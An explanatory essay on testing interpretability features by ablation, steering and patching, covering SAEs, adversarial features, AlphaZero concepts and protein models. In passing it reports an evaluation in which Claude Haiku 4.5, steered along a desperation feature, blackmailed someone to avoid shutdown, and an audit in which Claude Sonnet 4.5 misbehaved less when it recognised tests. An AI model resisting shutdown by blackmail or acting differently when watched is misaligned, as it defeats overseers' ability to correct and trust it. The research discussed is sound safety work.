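Researchers often test an internal feature by editing it and observing the model's output. For example, they have altered the Othello network's internal representation of the board, deleted a probe's direction, and turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature. A change in the output shows that the edit had an effect, but it may not confirm that the feature's label is correct.

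### Ablation, steering and patching

*Ablation* removes a feature. If a feature has direction d and activity f on some token, zero-ablation replaces the activations h with h − f d. Mean-ablation sets the activity to its average instead of zero. *Steering* adds a chosen multiple s of the direction, giving h + s d, whether or not the feature was active.

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save one component's activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component seems to matter for recalling where a landmark is.

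Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour, while steering and patching test whether changing the feature is sufficient to produce it. Both conclusions hold only for the prompts tested and with the rest of the model as it is. Suppose the shop's assistant sends a false parcel message whenever either of two features is active, and both are active. Ablating one changes nothing, although each is sufficient to produce the message. If the assistant sends the message only when both features are active, ablating either one stops it, but turning up one while the other is inactive does nothing. Some networks also have backup components that are normally inactive and take over when researchers ablate another component, so an ablation that changes nothing doesn't prove that the feature wasn't contributing.

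As in amnesic probing, the damage from an ablation has to be compared with the damage from a control. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed nine SAE features from Gemma 2 2B during a task in which the prompt assigns labels to groups of words. The model then answered only 18.4 per cent of the questions it had previously got right. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy on those questions at 93.6 per cent, averaged over 20 trials. The model therefore needs at least some of the first nine features for this task, but it may not need all of them.

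In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues use the example of refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. If changing a layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. This result doesn't show that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work against a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's restrictions).

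The same effect can also fit several meanings. Suppose turning up the "deception" feature makes the assistant tell customers that late parcels are on time. A feature for reassuring people or avoiding blame could do the same. To tell these meanings apart, the shop needs to test a case where they would lead to different results. For example, turning up a reassurance feature should not make the assistant lie about a parcel that arrived early, but turning up a deception feature might.

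### The subspace illusion

Makelov and colleagues found that patching a direction can change the output exactly as expected even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Their smallest example is a network that takes in a number x and outputs the same number. In between, it computes three activations, (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The third activation carries x to the output. The first also equals x but is *disconnected*, meaning it can't affect the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0.

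Suppose x is 1, so the activations are (1, 0, 1), and we copy in values from a run where x was 5 and the activations were (5, 0, 5).

| What we copy | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First activation | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second activation | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second activations | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third activation | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Activity along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

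The direction v in the last row lies halfway between the first two activations. The activity along v is 1/√2 in the original run and 5/√2 in the other, so the patch adds 4/√2 times v, or (2, 2, 0). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The difference between the two runs comes from the disconnected activation, and the patch adds half of it to the dormant activation, which changes the output. Someone who saw only this row might conclude that the network stores x along v, even though the third activation still equals 1.

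Something similar happened in GPT-2 Small, which completes "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads (components that move information between words) in layers 7 and 8 send a signal about the position of the repeated name. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to predict the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing.

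Makelov and colleagues searched automatically for a direction in that MLP that, when patched, would make the model favour the wrong name. Patching the direction they found removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. Patching the whole MLP, which includes this direction, slightly strengthened the preference. When they deleted the disconnected part of the direction, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

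The same search found a much better direction in the residual stream. Patching it removed 140.7 per cent of the preference, so on average the model favoured the wrong name. Deleting the part of the direction that the relevant later heads can't read reduced the effect only to 127.5 per cent. The heads in layers 7 and 8 also write to this direction, as expected if it carries their signal.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice to the way those researchers trained and evaluated their directions.

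The small network supports the first objection. Its activations (x, 0, x) are the sum of (x/2, x/2, 0), which lies along v, and (x/2, −x/2, x). The first part contributes x to the output and the second contributes −x + x = 0, so on this description v carries the signal and the rest cancels out. Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice of description is arbitrary in this example, but they think it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components in a real model contains signals that happen to cancel exactly. The result with random weights favours their view, because that effect can't depend on anything the layer had learned.

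### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

A method called ROME rewrites a fact in a language model by changing the weights of one MLP layer. For example, it can make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change adds a × (b · h) to the layer's output. The list b makes b · h large when the activations h represent the Eiffel Tower, and a pushes later layers towards "Rome". ROME's developers first used a form of patching to locate the layers that seemed to store such facts. But Hase and others found in 2023 that the edit also works in layers where the fact supposedly isn't stored.

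Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation by showing that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an edit of the activations along one direction, so it too can work by activating a dormant pathway. The edit can therefore succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact, as long as that layer receives activations identifying the tower and has some route to the output.

Other researchers have found that editing one fact often fails to change facts that follow from it. We would expect this if an edit overrides the model's answer without changing the knowledge behind it, though other explanations are possible.

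### Features that detect but don't steer

Editing a feature can also have no effect, even when its name seems accurate. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary findings from May, describes two features that respond to the word "green" and related contexts. Both were active at the same point in the prompt "What is the color of grass?" They had similar top examples, and both directly raised the scores of words for green. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other had no effect.

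The two features differed in which later features they influenced. The first influenced features about naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The second influenced features about hex codes, which represent colours as strings of digits and letters. The researchers therefore predicted that the second feature would affect the answer to "What is the hex value of green?" Inhibiting it changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. This is good evidence for the narrower label because the original label, "green", gave no reason to expect an effect on one question and not the other.

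Anthropic then collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature could change the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked each group's features by how likely they were to do so. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing scores 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most activated each feature, which is how features are usually described. It scored 0.381 when it also saw the later features that each one influenced, and 0.355 when it saw the words each one promoted as well. Ten groups are too few for precise estimates, but the texts alone were of little help.

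The same problem arose in a safety test of Claude Haiku 4.5, where several features seemed to represent desperation. In a fictional scenario, the model could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone. Turning up one feature made it do so, while turning up the others had no effect. The effective feature fed into later features about acting on desperation, while the others fed into features about discussing it.

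*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why a feature's activity is a poor guide to its effects. Suppose two activations always have the same value and the output equals the second. The first then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone doesn't affect the output. Observing more text can't show which activation determines the output, because the two never differ. Guo and colleagues proved more generally that if an edit moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary in the data, the data are compatible with an effect of any size, positive or negative. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem similarly relied on being able to change a model's behaviour without changing its importance scores.

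With access to the model's weights, researchers can get the missing information from the gradient. If F is the output and Δ is a small edit to the activations, the effect is approximately

Δ · ∇F(h)

Guo and colleagues tested this on four language models by ablating single features. When the ablation had an effect, gradients correctly predicted 91 to 97 per cent of the time whether the right answer's score would rise or fall. Linear probes did so 17 to 35 per cent of the time. The probes did worse than guessing partly because they often predicted no change, which counted as wrong. They read only the last token, where many of the features were never active.

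Gradients predict the effects of edits less reliably as the edits get larger. When the researchers steered features by their maximum observed activity, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect correctly for nearly all of them. At five times the maximum, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used ten times the maximum, so it is weak evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strength.

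A feature's effect can also vary between prompts. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many contexts and compared how the scores of all possible next words changed. Few features had a consistent effect. They distinguish *value-like* features, tied to information such as the country a city is in, from *pointer-like* features, which support operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Removing a copying feature might lower the score of "apple" in one prompt and "table" in another, so its effects would look unrelated even though it did the same job in both. Value-like features had more regular effects, but these usually couldn't be reduced to a single direction either. A feature with inconsistent effects may therefore still have the right name, especially if the name describes an operation.

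Researchers who want features for both detection and control may need to select for both. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

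### Testing thousands of features

Testing many features for effects risks chance findings, as in the dead salmon experiment. If 1,000 features have no effect and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 50 will appear to have one. Enkhbayar (2025) points out in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* that the usual ways of validating features, including interventions, don't control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among those reported. The paper's remedy is knockoffs, the artificial copies that statisticians also use to test input features.

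*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) uses repeated ablations instead. For each feature, the researcher starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each new prompt that ablating the feature will hurt the model's performance. If the feature is unnecessary, the bets are at best fair, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore stop at any time without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

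The threshold is higher when one tests many features. To report k features out of K with a false discovery rate of at most 5 per cent, each must have turned its $1 into at least

K / (0.05 × k)

Khera tested 89 candidate features in GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John, and six passed. By this formula, each of the six needed a value of at least 89 / (0.05 × 6), or about 297. Five of the six had published descriptions that fit the task. The knockoffs method selected no features from the same data.

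A feature that passes the test is probably necessary for the model's performance on this task. Passing doesn't show that the feature's name is accurate, and some of the 83 features that failed may have small effects or backups.

### Does the name matter if the tool works?

Someone who only wants to change or monitor a model might not care whether a feature's name is right, as long as the feature works well. By that standard, SAEs have a mixed record. Hoang and colleagues report that in AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and others, SAE features were unreliable for steering and often did worse than simpler methods.

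Google DeepMind's interpretability team also stopped prioritising SAEs in 2025, announcing the change in a post called *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. The team had expected a classifier built from a few interpretable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. SAEs also did poorly at removing particular knowledge from a model, known as unlearning.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains the team's reasoning further. The team still considers SAEs a powerful way to find things that nobody thought to look for. SAEs have revealed that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and that models can plan ahead without the plan appearing in their output. They have also helped researchers extract a hidden goal from a model. The team recommends that researchers who already know what they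 are looking for build a dataset to study it directly. A wrong label does less harm during discovery if researchers go on to test it.

The December post also reports that the team no longer aims to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now measures progress on *proxy tasks*, objective tests that stand in for a real safety goal, and tries the simplest methods first. The post's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0 per cent because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

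But even in this example, it matters what the direction represents. Subtracting a direction for caution or concern for others might also increase misbehaviour, but that wouldn't show how the model acts when it believes nobody is testing it. The auditors can use the 8 per cent figure to answer their question only if the direction represents awareness of being evaluated and the edit has no other important effects. Google DeepMind acknowledges that ruling out side effects is a core difficulty. The team also warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

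Critics worry that the pragmatic approach will discourage basic research. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability methods must beat simpler ones on a metric, the work that survives will be whatever does so, whether or not it produces understanding. Joshi and colleagues see a role for proxy tasks but argue that researchers need causal reasoning to judge when success on them should carry over to new conditions.

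Anthropic has since made a similar change. Its interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more problems. Another is that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

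These uses make it more important for labels to be true, because there may be no written reasoning to check them against. The shop can steer its assistant to send fewer false parcel messages without knowing what the feature represents, since it can check the order records to see whether the steering worked. An auditor who sees that the "deception" feature was inactive and concludes that the assistant wasn't lying may have no such check. That conclusion follows only if the feature would have been active during a lie.

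The same problem arises in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. If one step relies on the "deception" feature to rule out deception, a wrong label undermines the argument, even if the feature has been useful for other purposes. One precaution is to treat labels as hypotheses and confirm them in other ways, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 with natural language autoencoders.

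## Can a feature match the world without matching a human concept?

A feature might track something real that nobody has named, and perhaps that nobody can see. It could then meet the standards of use and tracking, but the standard of fit would not apply because there would be no human concept to compare it with. People usually look for a better label when one turns out to be wrong, but in this case there might be no existing label to find.

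### Training on the wrong labels

The best-known evidence for features that match the world but not a human concept comes from *adversarial examples*, images altered so slightly that people notice no difference but a classifier gets them wrong. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations often change patterns that help to predict what a picture shows. Many researchers had seen adversarial examples as a malfunction.

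They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if it tends to agree with the class:

E[y × f(x)] > 0

It is also *robust* if this average stays above zero when an adversary makes the most damaging permitted change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

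Suppose the pictures show dogs (y = 1) and cats (y = −1), and two features both equal y on every ordinary picture, so the average of y times the feature is 1 for each. One feature measures the shape of the ears, and the largest permitted change to a picture moves it by 0.1. The other measures a faint texture, and the same change moves it by 2. Under attack, the average falls to 0.9 for the ears but to −1 for the texture, which then indicates the wrong animal every time. Training a classifier only for accuracy on ordinary pictures does not favor the ears, because both features predict the label perfectly there.

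Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain anything like this texture. They altered each photograph in a collection slightly until a trained classifier assigned it to a chosen class, then labeled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained new classifiers on these pictures alone and tested them on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. The table shows the percentage the new classifiers got right on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and on a subset of the larger ImageNet collection.

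| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, new class determined by the old one | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog is relabelled "cat" and every cat "ship", a classifier that learns from visible shapes will call dogs cats and get almost every ordinary photograph wrong. The new classifier got 43.7 per cent right, so it must have used something else in the pictures that the alterations had changed and that people can't see.

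### How far does the result generalise?

In a published comment on the experiment, Gabriel Goh pointed out that a tiny alteration might include a trace of a visible feature, such as slightly more catlike ears. When the new labels are random, the classifier can learn from even a trace. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed in *Discussion and Author Responses*, but such traces can't explain the last row, where the visible shapes still strongly indicate the old class.

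Eric Wallace objected that the labels came from a classifier trained on correctly labelled photographs, so the new classifier may only have learned what the old one had learned. Engstrom and colleagues accept this description. They reply that the old classifier could transfer useful information only if the alterations contained patterns that help classify ordinary photographs, which is their claim.

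Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't fool other networks and that a new classifier can't learn from. These seem to be plain malfunctions, and Ilyas and colleagues never denied that such cases exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats the relabelling experiment and calls such malfunctions "adversarial bugs".

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised a more serious challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They made pictures containing only robust or only non-robust features and trained networks on them in four ways, three of which don't use labels. They trained a linear probe on each network and compared its accuracy with that of a probe on a network trained on ordinary pictures. On one dataset, non-robust pictures gave 64.5 per cent of the ordinary accuracy when the network was trained with labels, but only 7.4 per cent with contrastive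 learning, which trains a network to produce similar activations for two altered versions of the same picture. For robust pictures, the corresponding figures were 88.0 and 77.5 per cent. The researchers conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

The result shows that these patterns are far less widely useful than ears or tails. It doesn't show that they fail to predict the labels, because training without labels does little to preserve a faint pattern that makes up almost none of the picture, however well that pattern predicts the class.

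The original experiment is also limited because its test photographs came from the same collections as its training photographs. A faint pattern could predict "ship" because of how people photographed ships or compressed the files, just as a hospital's stamp could predict pneumonia. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim to medicine, where this possibility matters most. To rule it out, researchers would have to test the classifiers on images that someone else had collected differently.

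### Noise, real patterns and artefacts

In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner observes that people had taken non-robust features to be either random noise or real patterns in the data. The relabelling experiment is strong evidence against noise, because noise in the training pictures would not help to classify new ones. Buckner adds a third possibility, that some of these features are *artefacts*, systematic patterns that arise from an interaction between an instrument and the world.

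For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn itself doesn't change. A listener who doesn't know about the Doppler effect would think the horn had changed, but someone who understands the effect can use the drop in pitch to work out the train's speed.

Buckner's other main example comes from mathematics. Adding up smooth waves can approximate a signal that jumps from 0 to 1. Near the jump, the sum overshoots to about 1.09, and adding more waves narrows the overshoot but never removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, but gives the wrong height. It might help a doctor time a heartbeat, but using its height to set a pacemaker's voltage would be dangerous. Whether such a pattern is a useful clue or an error depends on the purpose.

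Some patterns that people can't detect are real. Many animals have four types of colour receptor, while most humans have three. A patch of plumage that looks dull to us may look striking to another bird because the feathers in that patch have physical properties that we can't see.

Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" shows how hard it is to justify distrusting a feature because it lacks a familiar name. Goodman defined "grue" as green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, yet only the first seems a sensible prediction. W. V. Quine suggested that we favour features like green because evolution shaped us to notice the ones that helped our ancestors survive. Non-robust features are by definition ones we don't notice. But Quine also expected mature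 sciences to outgrow our everyday sense of similarity, so on this view the lack of a name is no reason to reject a feature that predicts well.

Explanations that rely on a feature nobody can ever grasp could be accurate and precise, but they may still never make people feel that they understand.

Buckner recommends applying many different methods to the same data to detect artefacts, because a pattern that appears with all of them is less likely to be an artefact of any one method. The evidence on non-robust features is mixed by this test. Networks with different architectures could learn from the relabelled pictures, but in Li, Wang and colleagues' experiments, networks trained without labels mostly could not.

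### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A pattern may also lack a name only because nobody has noticed it yet. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such patterns in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. They then tried to teach these patterns to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

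They assumed that each concept is a direction in AlphaZero's activation space. To choose a move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and selects the one it rates highest. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations t moves into the chosen continuation, and z⁻ₜ the activations t moves into a worse one. The researchers looked for a direction v with

v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ at every move t

and picked the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which favours directions that use few neurons. For example, suppose the activations are (3, 1) and then (4, 1) in the chosen continuation, and (1, 1) and then (1, 2) in the worse one. The direction (1, 0) satisfies both conditions, since 3 > 1 and 4 > 1, and it uses only one neuron. They searched in positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be ones it had learned late in training.

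Most of the directions were of no use for teaching, so they applied two filters:

- *Teachability*: they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
- *Novelty*: they tried to rebuild v from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations on its own games, and then from those on human games. They kept v only if its own games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

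Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters. A direction that passes the novelty filter is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but a human may still have had the idea.

Each grandmaster had to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions before solving new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were.

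| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The published table lists the last score as 7 of 15, but the reported gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16. The four players' combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to that central square. This weakness made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. After studying this concept, the grandmaster scored 2 out of 4, up from 0. The players described some of AlphaZero's ideas as new or "not natural".

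The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Any whole-number changes with that pattern and average have a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors above zero. The gain is probably not due to chance, but a study of four people can't establish much more.

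It is also unclear what the players learned. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the gain shows that the players agreed with AlphaZero more often. Seeing a dozen surprising solutions might have led them to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players at this level are less likely to be affected. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves on unrelated positions would help settle the question. The researchers did make this comparison with the student networks, which learned much less from random positions than from positions chosen for a concept. So the puzzles for a concept share something that a network can learn, though the researchers say it isn't obvious what it is.

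The approach may be hard to apply outside games. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) points out that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists have to explain their methods to their peers. It also reports that Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics, worries that computers will soon produce solutions physicists can't understand.

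### Checking protein features against biology

Protein models offer a better test of whether features match the world, because biologists have spent decades recording what parts of proteins do. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict amino acids much as a chatbot's model predicts words. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that InterPLM trained SAEs on one such model and found thousands of features corresponding to binding sites, structural patterns and functional units. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) reports similar results for the DNA model Evo 2, including features that correlate with exons, the parts of a gene that cells keep when they make proteins, and introns, the parts they cut out.

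*RumiFold* (2026) shows how to check such features systematically. It trained SAEs with 16,384 features on a model that folds proteins and answers questions about their function. It then compared the features with the annotations of 100,000 proteins in Swiss-Prot, an expert-curated database. The annotations covered 562 concepts that apply to single amino acids, such as binding to a particular molecule, and 8,714 that apply to whole proteins, such as belonging to a family.

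By their rule, 13.7 per cent of the features matched a concept, compared with 1.1 per cent for an untrained set of features. With more than 9,000 concepts to choose from, some matches will occur by chance, but the much lower rate for the untrained set suggests that most of the matches are real.

However, the researchers had already trained this model on Gene Ontology terms, a standard vocabulary for protein functions, and they took some of the concepts they checked from the same vocabulary. Part of the agreement may therefore come from this training. Most of the matching features also detect a protein family or a functional unit, which a model might recognise from similar sequences without representing what the protein does.

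The other 86 per cent of the features could be unnamed biology, combinations of known concepts, or artifacts of the SAE. A database can't distinguish between these, because it contains only what people have already recorded. A language model can describe any feature, but the description may be false. GPT-5 described all 16,384 features of an SAE trained on a different protein model and assigned 2,984 of them to binding sites. Biologists could test one of these descriptions on a protein with no recorded binding site by changing the amino acids where the feature is active and measuring whether the protein still binds. This could confirm that a feature tracks something real before anyone has a name for it.

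### Do capable models find the same features?

If unnamed features reflect something in the world, different models should learn the same ones. The *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh and others proposed in 2024, predicts something similar. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that, under this hypothesis, images, text and brain activity are all projections of one underlying reality, and models represent that reality in increasingly similar ways as they grow and improve.

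The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, associated with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, suggests why this might happen. A gas contains vast numbers of molecules, but its effects on distant things depend almost entirely on a few summaries, such as temperature and pressure. If most of the world can be summarised this way, very different minds should arrive at the same summaries, and many human concepts would be among them.

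Researchers usually test for convergence by giving two models the same items and comparing which items each model represents as similar. *Neighbour overlap* measures the share of each item's closest neighbours that the two models have in common. If the three closest to "cat" are "dog", "lion" and "tiger" in one model and "dog", "tiger" and "mouse" in the other, the overlap is 2/3. Global measures, such as *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), compare the similarities among all the items at once.

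*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. Other recent work disputes the extent of convergence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and others corrected similarity scores for the similarity expected by chance, which they estimated by shuffling. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), global similarity then mostly stopped increasing with model size, while neighbour overlap still increased. Larger models were therefore more alike in which items they placed close together, but mostly not in how close they placed them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction may have removed the global trend, because it was applied to the highest score among many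 layers, so global convergence remains an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, while trained models had only 0.612. Much of the similarity between models must therefore come from their shared architecture, so a high CKA score alone is poor evidence that they represent the world in the same way. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, which is about whether trained models become more alike as they improve.

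Shared training data could also explain some of the agreement. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models and found that concepts related by topic clustered reliably in three, but synonyms with different wording did so in only one. We would expect this if the models had learned which words occur together in similar collections of text. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds against treating convergence as evidence that models are recovering the structure of reality, since they may share only a statistical model of their data.

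Models could converge strongly without converging on human concepts. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on their relabelled pictures, the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from the pictures. The different networks had apparently learned the same patterns, which people can't see.

Chess provides a cleaner test of whether models learn the same concepts as people, because AlphaZero never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could still read many human chess concepts from its activations. Shared data can't explain this, so the game itself probably makes some concepts useful to any strong player. But Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* that, in another chess model of grandmaster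 strength, probes could read human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers and only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations. Those layers might instead hold the same concepts in a form the probes couldn't read, as happened with the Othello network when researchers looked for "black" and "white" instead of "mine" and "yours".
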